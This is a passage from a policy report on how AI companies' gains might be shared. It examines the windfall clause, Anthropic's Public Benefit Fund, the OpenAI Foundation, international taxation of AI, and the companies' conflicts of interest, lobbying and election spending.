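The size of the pledge matters most. The $2 trillion firm in the table above would donate 8.5% of its profit. In the two-firm example, if both firms pledged that share, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.43, leaving a 57% chance of disaster. The schedule O'Keefe and colleagues proposed could therefore raise a great deal of money but do almost nothing for safety. A clause strong enough to change the race would have to take most of the winnings, and few boards would agree to that.

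### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

None of the leading developers has adopted a clause of this kind, but two have set aside shares. Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, and that its board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, says the fund received nearly 850 million shares. It puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share, 50% above the baseline, which is the $83 listing price.

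At the listing price, the fund's shares were worth about $71 billion. TechCrunch's estimate of $80 billion used a price of $95. By 24 November the shares had fallen below $83, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* in Dagens PS.

If the price reached $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would own 7% of a company worth about $2.1 trillion, or some $148 billion. It would have captured about 11 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's gain in value since listing. The extra shares are discretionary, as Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out, so Anthropic overstates the commitment when it describes this on its website as "a structure that increases the stake as the company grows". As of October, the company had not said whether the stake would have a ceiling.

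The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it can pay individuals directly, which an ordinary charity could not easily do. It also avoids the rule that a private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. On $71 billion, that would be about $3.5 billion a year. Anthropic has not yet moved shares to a public charity, and it gets no tax deduction until it does. The law also requires less disclosure from limited liability companies than from foundations.

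The fund's first commitment is the $200 million for research on AI and work that Anthropic promised in June, four months before it announced the fund. That is about 0.3% of the fund's value at the listing price. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

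Employees' gifts could reach charities sooner. Anthropic matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. About half of its employees take part, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). If a longer-serving employee pledges $1 million of shares, charity receives $4 million, and the other shareholders bear $3 million of that through dilution.

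The company has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's share could reach $53 billion. Most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring, and some will put them in accounts that let donors recommend grants later, so the money may take years to reach a working charity.

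Anthropic says that about 20% of its stock will go to the public good. The largest part of that was pledged by its seven founders personally, not by the company.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The foundation received a stake of about 26%.

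The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites a tax filing obtained by The New York Times. About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. At OpenAI's March valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, though OpenAI has sold shares since October 2025, which will have reduced the foundation's percentage.

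The foundation's spending has been tiny next to those assets. The nonprofit reported expenses of $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its commercial arm, and it gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 2.5 cents for every $100 it held at year-end. The comparison is a little unfair because the foundation started the year with $14 million and received its stake only in October.

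Grants have grown quickly since then. In March the foundation promised at least $1 billion within a year. It has approved that much in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). In May it committed $250 million to help workers and economies disrupted by AI. The money covers grants, partnerships and practical projects, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives as Wall Street Prepares* (2026).

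Even so, $1 billion is about 0.6% of the foundation's assets. If the 5% rule for private foundations applied, the foundation would have to distribute more than $8 billion a year. Its larger pledge of $25 billion, for health and what it calls AI resilience, has no deadline and would take 25 years at the current rate. The foundation also has a practical problem, since nearly all its wealth is in a company that is not yet publicly traded.

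In 2025 nearly all of the money, $40.5 million, went to 208 community nonprofits, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). This year's priorities include Alzheimer's research, public health data, safer AI tools for young people, defences against biological threats, and the effects of AI on jobs.

### How the promises compare with the clause

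| | Windfall clause | Anthropic's fund | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 50% of the top slice of profit | 5% of shares | About 26% of shares when OpenAI restructured, plus rights to more |
| Value now | Nothing from either company | Under $71 billion | $167 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Trigger | Profit above 0.1% of world output | None for the 5%, then the board's choice after set price rises | None |
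| Recipients | Left open, possibly worldwide | Nonprofits or "specific populations" | Mostly health, AI resilience, jobs and community groups |
| Control | Left open, with accountability as one aim | Anthropic | The foundation's board, which also controls OpenAI |

Both companies have set aside more than the windfall clause would require of them today. A fund that owns shares also holds something valuable before the company makes any profit, whereas the clause pays nothing until a firm is enormous.

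The windfall clause would raise more than an equity stake only if profits became extraordinary. The payment would exceed a 5% stake's claim on profit once a firm earned over about $1.5 trillion a year, and a 26% stake's claim only at about $16 trillion, or 13% of world output. OpenAI's earlier cap on investors' returns was also meant for such extremes, but the company has dropped it. The clause would, however, provide cash every year, while a shareholder gets cash only from dividends or selling shares.

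The two stakes would not do much for safety either. In the two-firm race above, a 5% pledge by every firm would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 58%. A 26% pledge would cut it to 49%, but only if rivals made the same pledge and valued the causes as highly.

Both companies also keep control of the shares they have set aside. The fund's stock has no vote until someone else buys it, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The seven founders direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board that would approve any extra shares for the fund, though Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it.

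OpenAI's charitable foundation formally controls the company, but Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the foundation's work on AI resilience.

### Whether charity chosen by insiders is public sharing

Critics object that a company that picks its own causes is practising philanthropy rather than sharing its gains. Dagens PS argues that when the very rich decide which problems matter most, a small group gains outsized influence over society. The objection has some force, given where the money is likely to go. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that the employees' money will go largely to groups linked with AI safety research and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. These may be excellent causes, but most Americans have never voted on them, and some of the money will go to the donors' own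 professional field.

Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". Dividing the fund among American residents would give each about two and a half shares, worth around $206 at the listing price. This would be simple and hard to manipulate, but it would give a surgeon as much as a laid-off translator. If the fund instead spent 5% of its value each year, it could pay $10,000 each to 350,000 people who had lost their jobs, or about $10 to every resident. Choosing who receives the money can therefore do more good than dividing it equally, and it could do even more good in poor countries, where a dollar goes further.

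The translator still has no claim on any of this money. Anthropic has not said who would qualify, when payments would begin or how to apply, and it can decide to spend the money on medical research instead. Under Alaska's dividend she would at least know the rules, and if the money came from a tax, she could vote against the people who spent it. The objection seems right here. The public may well benefit from both funds, but it owns no part of them and cannot direct them.

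Insiders' choices are also easier to trust in some fields than others. Outsiders can check whether a grant for Alzheimer's research produced a treatment. They have a harder time judging whether Anthropic or OpenAI is funding the right research on job losses, because both companies sell products that might cause those losses.

The companies could answer much of the criticism without giving up flexibility, for example by publishing eligibility rules, committing to spend a minimum each year and letting outsiders allocate part of the money. OpenAI made a start in 2025 with a commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. The commission recommended giving the nonprofit much more money and consulting communities about how AI affects them, but OpenAI did not have to follow its advice.

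Anthropic recently gave $50 million, from outside the fund, to the city of San Francisco, or about $60 for each resident. This gives the public more say in how the money is spent, because the city's government answers to local voters.

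## Who counts as the public: sharing across borders

Most proposals so far treat the public as the people of the United States. Sanders's payments would go to American residents, OpenAI's wealth fund to "every citizen" and Anthropic's capital accounts to "every American", and Trump Accounts require a Social Security number. The windfall clause and the two companies' share funds could send money abroad but are not required to.

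AI affects people across national borders. OpenAI says ChatGPT has a billion users, about three times the population of the United States. Developers train their models on text from all over the world, and AI can take work from a call centre in Manila as easily as from one in Ohio. But the profits go mostly to companies in the United States and to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea.

Both developers say the answer should be global. In its April paper, OpenAI focuses on the United States but says the solutions must ultimately reach everyone, according to The Decoder. But in the passages Gardels quotes, citizens would own part of the fund, while "people everywhere" should be able to use AI. The principles of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for foreign governments, include keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America (OpenAI, 2025).

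Anthropic started with the United States because its headquarters are there and Americans use Claude more than people in any other country. It wants the subject on the agenda of the G7 and the coming AI summit in Geneva, according to the page that introduces Amodei's essay. In its framework, Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection and urges other countries to build systems for paying benefits, but it does not explain how poor countries would fund those benefits.

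### Three grounds for a claim

A person outside the United States might claim a share of AI's gains because she helped make the technology, because she lost her livelihood to it, or because every person counts equally.

| Person | Contributed to training data | Lost work to AI | Equal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist in Lagos whose books a developer used | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Call-centre agent in Manila whose job AI took | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
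| Farmer in Malawi with no internet connection | No | No | Yes |
| Well-paid blogger in Seattle | Yes | No | Yes |

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, treat profit sharing partly as payment for the centuries of human work behind training data. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, suggests giving developers broad exemptions from copyright law in exchange for a living income for everyone else. If payments followed each person's contribution, rich countries would collect most of the money, since about half of all websites are in English. If the data is instead treated as an inheritance from earlier generations, nobody alive has a better claim to it than anyone else, so the shares should be equal. This view also explains why AI developers in particular should pay.

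Sharing AI's gains with the people it harms would reach some who need help but miss many of the poorest. Yelizarova, a researcher at the Windfall Trust, worries that machines could become cheaper than even the lowest-paid workers, leading companies to bring production home from poorer countries. A young Malawian who would otherwise have found factory work in 2035 would then lose a great deal without ever having had a job. Governments also seldom accept claims for such losses from people abroad. The United States compensated some of its own workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, but not foreign workers who lost theirs to American competitors.

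An argument from people's equal standing includes everyone, but by itself it applies as much to oil fortunes as to AI. Americans can argue that they supply the electricity and research grants and would fund any future rescue. That seems a fair reason for them to get a larger share, but not the whole. Sanders's case for his fund relies on the work of creators around the world, yet he would pay only US residents.

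If the $350 billion a year he hopes for were divided among the world's 8.3 billion people, each would get $42, compared with $1,020 for each American resident under his bill. Yelizarova would start with the poorest communities. Divided among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, the same money would give each about $440, or 40% of a year's income at $3 a day.

### Taxes where the customers are

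Under rules that go back to the 1920s, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. An AI developer can sell subscriptions in Kenya without one. Some governments therefore charge a digital services tax on revenue from local users. France has charged 3% since 2019 and Britain 2% since 2020.

On 21 November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed an EU-wide 3% tax. It would apply to online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data, for companies with more than €750 million of revenue worldwide and at least €50 million in the EU, according to Townhall's *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the tax. The tax would cover Google and Meta but miss most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell,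 which is subscriptions and paid use of their models. Local businesses would also bear part of the cost. After Britain introduced its own digital tax, Google added a 2% surcharge to advertising there.

Any EU government can veto the proposed European tax on Big Tech, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. In June 2026, Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax (CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). Canada withdrew its own digital services tax in 2025 under American threats, according to Antena 3's *Donald Trump anunță tarife de 100% pentru țările europene*.

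The amounts at stake favour the United States in a dispute over the EU's proposed digital services tax. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *U.S. Consumer Watchdog Slams Proposed European Digital Services Tax* (2026), a lobby group's press release, puts the expected revenue at about €35 billion over seven years, or €5 billion a year. The EU sells more than €500 billion of goods to the United States every year, so it would risk about €100 of exports for each €1 of tax.

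Poorer countries have put their hopes in a United Nations tax convention, which would come with a protocol on cross-border services. Governments want the protocol to include AI, Pinner reported in August (*Nations Want AI Covered In UN Tax Pact's Services Protocol*, 2026). Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December and must send a final text to the General Assembly in September 2027. Eight countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, voted against the terms of the negotiation (Bajpai, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, 2026). The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025 (Eurodad, *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*).

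The United States cannot veto the convention, but it will bind only the countries that join. The text may also be weak. In Nairobi, Pakistan warned that the latest draft grants no right to tax, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page that campaigners update during the talks. Sierra Leone's delegate complained that the article on taxing the very rich only "ensures effective discussion about taxation".

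Some countries can already tax payments to foreign AI suppliers. Where no treaty with the United States forbids it, a government can require local firms to withhold, for example, 10% of what they pay these suppliers. Most African countries have no such treaty. However, a supplier may raise its prices by about 10% to compensate, and the US government could still retaliate.

### The global minimum tax

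In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax wherever they book their profits. Suppose an American developer books $1 billion in profit on an island that taxes it at 5%. The developer owes another $100 million, which the island can collect. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates.

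In January 2026, 147 members of the negotiating group excused companies with American parents from the last two steps of the global minimum tax because they judged that American law already taxes foreign profits well enough. Only the United States qualified when the exemption began, according to RSM. The exemption does not cover a host country's own top-up tax, so countries where the profits are booked can still collect it, as JD Supra's *What a relief* explains. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges prefer this to abandoning the tax altogether.

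A country that only buys AI over the internet lost little from the exemption, because it would have gained almost nothing without it. The last step divides the missing tax among countries according to the group's staff and physical assets, and such a country hosts neither. The other half of the 2021 deal would have helped importers more, but governments never brought it into force. It would have let countries tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10% of revenue, divided in proportion to local sales. Even under that rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing until their profits exceeded 10% of revenue.

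### A fund for everyone on earth

The Windfall Trust is working on an institution that would not depend on taxing rights. The Future of Life Institute describes the idea as a fund in which everyone born on earth would hold a share. If OpenAI gave it the 5% of its stock that Altman has discussed, each person's share would be worth about $5.

Yelizarova lists several ways to fill the fund and finds a weakness in each. Companies could contribute from their profits, but they can hide or shift them. Shares are harder to hide, but the fund must get them early, before anyone knows which firms will succeed. Developers could require customers that automate many jobs to pay into the fund, though the developers would have to act together. Governments could contribute tax revenue, which would be hard to coordinate.

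*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* also proposes an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI. These purchases would be hard to block, since anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares. But a fund that pays the market price would spread ownership without capturing any of the gains that earlier investors have made. Owners can refuse to donate shares, and the government of the country where the company is based can block a donation.

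Rules about selling shares would matter too. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and most people, short of cash and unused to markets, sold them cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova prefers the example of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino income. Tribal law protects the payments, and children's money stays in trust until they grow up.

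### Access to AI as a form of sharing

OpenAI's head of policy argues in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right* that everyone has a "Right to AI". Access can be valuable even to people who own no part of an AI company. In the translation example, a customer in Nairobi would save up to $7.25 a page. But Seger and colleagues distinguish wider use from wider sharing of profits, and the difference matters to the Nairobi translator, who may have free use of a chatbot but no money for rent. Klinova, who works on AI for development at the UN, thinks lower-income countries need systems built with them for their own problems, as well as money and access.

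The US government can cut off access to advanced AI models within hours. Its June controls on Anthropic's newest models applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled the models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has kept the power to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

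Freely downloadable models are much safer from this, since nobody can recall a copy. Their users still need chips and electricity, and the United States controls exports of the best chips. Teodoreanu (2026) reports in *Statele Unite impun o nouă rundă de taxe vamale* that in November Trump also threatened a huge tax on American companies that build data centres abroad. Host countries can tax data centres because they are physically there, so the threat could also cut off this source of revenue.

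### What governments outside the United States have done

| Place | In force | Only proposed or under negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | National Growth Fund | Fund of 162 trillion won; "people's dividend" |
| Britain | 2% digital services tax; £500 million start-up fund | |
| EU | National digital taxes in several member states | 3% tax across the EU |
| Gulf states | State investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | |
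| United Nations | | Tax convention and services protocol |

South Korea has the most ambitious plans. The National Growth Fund, which the government announced in August 2025 and opened that December, combines public money with private capital, including small investors' savings. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, suggested a "people's dividend" from the AI boom. The stock market fell by as much as 5.1% before recovering part of the loss, according to Finance.ua's *Южная Корея может ввести налог на прибыль от ИИ*. Kim then explained that he meant extra tax receipts, not a new tax, and the president's office said the idea was not official policy.

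President Lee Jae Myung included a larger version in the budget. On 2 November he asked parliament for a fund of 162 trillion won, about $120 billion, from windfall tax revenue generated by the chip boom (The Korea Times' *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget*, 2026). That is about $2,300 per resident, but the money would all stay in the country and pay for education, regional economies and new industries rather than dividends. South Korea can do this with existing taxes because its AI winners, Samsung and SK hynix, make enormous taxable profits.

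Gulf states have bought stakes in AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. The returns belong to those two states. So far, the governments that share in AI's profits are mostly those that already had chipmakers or oil money.

### A country that imports all its AI

In a hypothetical country of 20 million people with no AI industry, 100,000 office workers each earn $10,000 a year and pay a quarter of it in tax. Local firms replace them all with a foreign AI service that costs $3,000 per job.

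The government loses $250 million a year in taxes on pay. The firms save $700 million after paying $300 million to the foreign supplier. A 25% company tax on that saving brings in $175 million, which leaves a gap of $75 million. If competition makes the firms pass the saving on to their customers, the gap is the full $250 million. Either way, the country as a whole is worse off unless the displaced workers find jobs that pay at least $3,000 on average. Replacing half their old wages would cost another $500 million.

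The table shows what each channel would bring in, assuming that the supplier earns a 30% margin.

| Channel | Yearly amount | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% levy on AI sales | $9 million | Washington, with tariffs |
| 10% withheld from payments to the supplier | $30 million | Washington; the supplier could also raise its price |
| Tax on the supplier's entire local profit | $23 million | The supplier's home country, by refusing a treaty |
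| The unused half of the 2021 deal | $4 million | The United States |
| Global minimum tax | $0 | |
| Equal world share of 5% of OpenAI, paying out 5% a year | $5 million | OpenAI's shareholders |
| Equal world share of a fund paying $350 billion a year | $840 million | Congress |

No tax on the supplier would make up for the loss, because the country has replaced a $1 billion wage bill with a $300 million import. Most of the gain remains in the country, with local firms or their customers, and the government can collect a share through its own profit and consumption taxes without anyone else's permission.

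The country would have no such option if the 100,000 had worked for foreign clients. When an American bank replaces its overseas call centre with AI, the bank records the saving in New York. The country loses $1 billion of export earnings and all $250 million of tax, and it has no AI imports to tax instead. Of the channels in the table, only the two funds would then pay it anything.

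## Do the companies making these proposals have conflicts of interest?

Many of the proposals for sharing AI's gains come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which stand to receive a good part of those gains. That stake is enough to create a conflict of interest, whether or not it influenced the proposals. Showing that it did requires evidence, such as what a company left out or lobbied against. Whether a proposal would work depends on its contents, and self-interested advice can be good, though critics often cite the companies' stake as a reason to dismiss their proposals.

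Both companies have a conflict of interest. Their shareholders would pay part of any tax on AI profits and would gain from cheaper electricity or weaker rivals, and both companies advise governments on these subjects. It is harder to tell whether the conflict shaped their proposals.

### What the companies could gain

Both companies need public goodwill. Two thirds of voters in November's NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Local opponents blocked or delayed an estimated $162 billion of American data centre projects between May 2024 and June 2025, according to Minutes' *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, Will Manidis's critique of the April paper. Manidis has worked in AI throughout his career and calls himself unabashedly pro-AI.

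A company benefits most from goodwill when it is about to sell shares. OpenAI is preparing to do so, and a 1% rise from its March valuation would be worth $8.5 billion, more than 4,000 times the $2 million in cash and credits that it set aside for research on its ideas. Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund a month before it listed on the stock market. The timing is consistent with the companies courting investors but doesn't prove it. Some investors may even have seen Anthropic's fund as a cost, because it holds 5% of the company.

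OpenAI also asked for public money for energy. In the passages Manidis quotes, it suggests investment credits, subsidies or government equity stakes to make it cheaper to expand the electricity grid. OpenAI's Stargate project is a planned $500 billion investment. If such measures cut its cost of capital by one percentage point, its backers would save $5 billion a year. Manidis thinks there is a reasonable case for public help with the grid but that OpenAI should have labelled the request as a business interest. OpenAI also wrote that data centres should pay their own way so that households don't subsidise them. The two positions are consistent only if the public gets something of equal value for its subsidy, such as shares in the power stations.

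Subsidised access to AI would bring customers to AI companies. If governments paid $10 a month for 10 million people to use AI, the suppliers would collect $1.2 billion a year. Manidis notes that OpenAI's proposed network of AI-equipped laboratories would also create publicly funded buyers for products like OpenAI's.

OpenAI could gain from light regulation, which would save it money and time. Anthropic could gain from the heavier rules it wants, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The accusation is plausible because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's sales. If mandatory testing cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.07% of its sales at the third-quarter rate, and a rival with sales of $200 million would spend 25%. Limiting the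 rules to the most capable models, as Anthropic suggests, would spare most small companies but not one that was trying to catch up with the leaders.

Zuckerman argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want state stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that shared in their profits would have a reason to regulate them lightly, keep cheaper Chinese models out and help them if they were losing money.

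A 5% stake would be weak insurance if officials thought only about money, because it would add little to the financial interest they already have through corporation tax. It might still be good political insurance, because a president who had praised the public's shares would find it awkward to harm the company. Zuckerman's argument fits the 50% stake in the Sanders bill better, but neither company has asked for one that large.

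Both companies are also paying for research that will help people judge their proposals. The Tax Foundation's study of taxes on pay and profits, for instance, will use money from a company whose future tax bill depends on those taxes. Funders can influence research without dictating its results, by choosing the questions and the researchers. Anthropic, for example, has published a research agenda for its Economic Futures Research Fund. Some evidence suggests that researchers can resist this influence. In the American guaranteed-income trial that Sam Altman helped to fund, researchers found that recipients worked less, a result that an advocate of such payments is unlikely to have wanted.

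### What critics say about OpenAI's paper

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed it and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that OpenAI's April proposals resemble several parts of the bill it helped defeat.

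| Subject | SB 1047 | OpenAI's 20 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Outside audits of the largest models | Audits, in future, for a narrow set of models that threaten national security |
| Accidents | A duty to report them | A system for sharing information about failures with the authorities |
| Access | A public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups | Affordable access to AI for everyone |
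| Whistleblowers | Legal protection | No equivalent |

The resemblance is closest on audits and accident reports. It is weaker on access, because researchers could have run models they chose on the public cluster, whereas a government could satisfy OpenAI's "Right to AI" by buying ChatGPT subscriptions.

Salvaggio allows a more sympathetic reading, in which OpenAI disliked the details of the bill or thought that states should not regulate AI. OpenAI's later conduct only partly supports this. The company does take part in state politics, and a January filing in California lists it as a sponsor of a political committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition (OpenAI, 2026). At the federal level, it backed an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary security testing of models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026), which tracks corporate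 influence on government. This falls short of the audits that OpenAI had proposed two months earlier, though OpenAI may have thought it was the most this White House would accept.

Salvaggio also objects that OpenAI wants the public to take over work that the company itself cut back. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. By his account, the team received 1% to 2%, on ageing hardware, before the company dissolved it. OpenAI now wants governments to help develop tools that protect models and prevent misuse. It also wants structured ways for the public to influence how models behave, which Salvaggio says it could set up immediately without any law.

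Manidis's main complaint is that OpenAI gives up nothing. OpenAI wrote that policymakers "could" raise taxes on capital, but it didn't say what it would pay, when or at what rate. It also used "could" for energy subsidies, so the wording alone doesn't show that it cared more about its own benefits. Manidis says that, without waiting for Congress, the company could put its own money into the wealth fund, pay separate electricity rates wherever it operates, and restore the cap on investors' profits that it dropped six months before publishing the paper.

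He also thinks that OpenAI misreads the New Deal. American employers accepted shorter hours and collective bargaining after decades of strikes, some deadly, had given workers enough political power to force a settlement. He notes that OpenAI proposes a formal voice for workers but doesn't mention collective bargaining. He finds that its proposals match bills that failed or ideas that never became bills. The 32-hour week, for example, never reached a floor vote. OpenAI named no sponsor, committee or route through Congress that would produce a different result.

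Some of this is out of date, because since April the OpenAI Foundation has committed $250 million to addressing the disruption of work and Altman has floated his 5% proposal. But the $250 million comes from the nonprofit, and OpenAI hasn't given up any shares. The earlier failed bills also count partly in OpenAI's favour, because other people wanted these policies first and OpenAI did not invent them to suit itself.

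OpenAI's omissions are better evidence that the conflict shaped the paper. None of its 20 ideas concerns copyright or competition policy, although either could move a lot of income away from AI developers. Authors and journalists are suing OpenAI, and the company lobbied on copyright and on antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Lawyers would tell a company to avoid writing about a subject it is fighting over in court, so a conflict can shape a document without anybody intending to mislead. The measures that Anthropic sorted by unemployment rate also omit payments to authors.

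### How good the replies are

OpenAI did disclose its interest when it warned, in a sentence that The Decoder quotes, that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". The disclosure helps readers, but the company still has a conflict of interest.

Some of OpenAI's proposals would also cost it money. If Congress raised the corporate tax rate from 21% to 28%, a developer with $100 billion of taxable profit would pay another $7 billion a year. Because of its losses, OpenAI would pay little or nothing extra for years, and it would pay a lot more only if it became very profitable. The proposal is still a real concession, because the tax is meant to reach large profits.

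Another reply is that people with no reason to help the companies want similar things. Manidis, for example, calls OpenAI's list almost exactly the agenda of Bernie Sanders. But companies that agree with Sanders in principle can still be self-interested about the amount, and Altman's figure is a tenth of Sanders's. The overlap also doesn't show that a public fund is the best policy. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises the same concern as Sanders about the concentration of wealth and power but favors a different remedy.

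Gardels expects large technology companies' proposals to serve mainly the companies themselves. He still takes OpenAI's paper seriously because governments have produced nothing as comprehensive. The blog Data Leverage also called many of the paper's ideas good and expressed hope the AI industry would adopt them.

A company can profit from a proposal and still be right about it, but its financial interest is a reason to have others check its claims. Outsiders can assess a tax on capital gains as well as the company can. They are much less able to check a forecast of job losses that draws on unreleased models and private data about how customers use them. The company's motive matters most for claims that are hard to check, and for promises, which depend on what the company will want to do later.

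### Lobbying in Washington

American companies must report every quarter how much they spend lobbying the federal government and on which subjects. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million for the first quarter. The other figures come from Fortune (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
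|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.36 million | $0.56 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.20 million |
| July to September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |
| First nine months of 2026 | $5.64 million | $3.75 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI use the same accounting method for lobbying spending, so their figures are comparable. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 1.2 cents on lobbying for every $100 of revenue, and OpenAI spent about 1.5 cents.

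The issues a company lobbies on are more informative than the amount it spends. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists export controls, energy, military use of AI, children's safety and three bills about AI and work, which, judging by their titles, concern job statistics and a commission on the future economy. It does not list taxation as an issue area or name the Sanders bill, which Sanders introduced 12 days before the quarter ended. The general heading "Workforce and Economy" could cover conversations about taxes, but nothing in the filing shows Anthropic pressing for the taxes that Amodei suggested that same month.

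OpenAI's lobbying record looks similar. In the first quarter it lobbied on AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, according to the Revolving Door Project. In the third quarter it added safety oversight and protection from antitrust law. Press accounts of its lobbying filings do not mention capital taxes or a public wealth fund.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a subject listed in a lobbying filing doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a bill. Anthropic, for instance, lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make developers pay the electricity costs of their data centres, but the filing alone doesn't show which side it was on.

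According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak says the industry's lobbying spending is as much about deterring regulation as about winning an industrial policy that supports AI companies. Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute and once advised the Federal Trade Commission. The subjects of the lobbying fit her view, since energy and infrastructure come up regularly and taxes don't.

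### Money in the 2026 midterms

Election spending was much larger, and people linked to OpenAI and Anthropic financed opposite sides. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation instead of differing state laws. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million of his own money in May, according to federal election records cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

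Public First, which favours regulation, says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. CNBC counted less in federal records compiled up to 20 October, about $39 million and $34 million respectively, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. That count covers only federal races and misses the last two weeks of the campaign.

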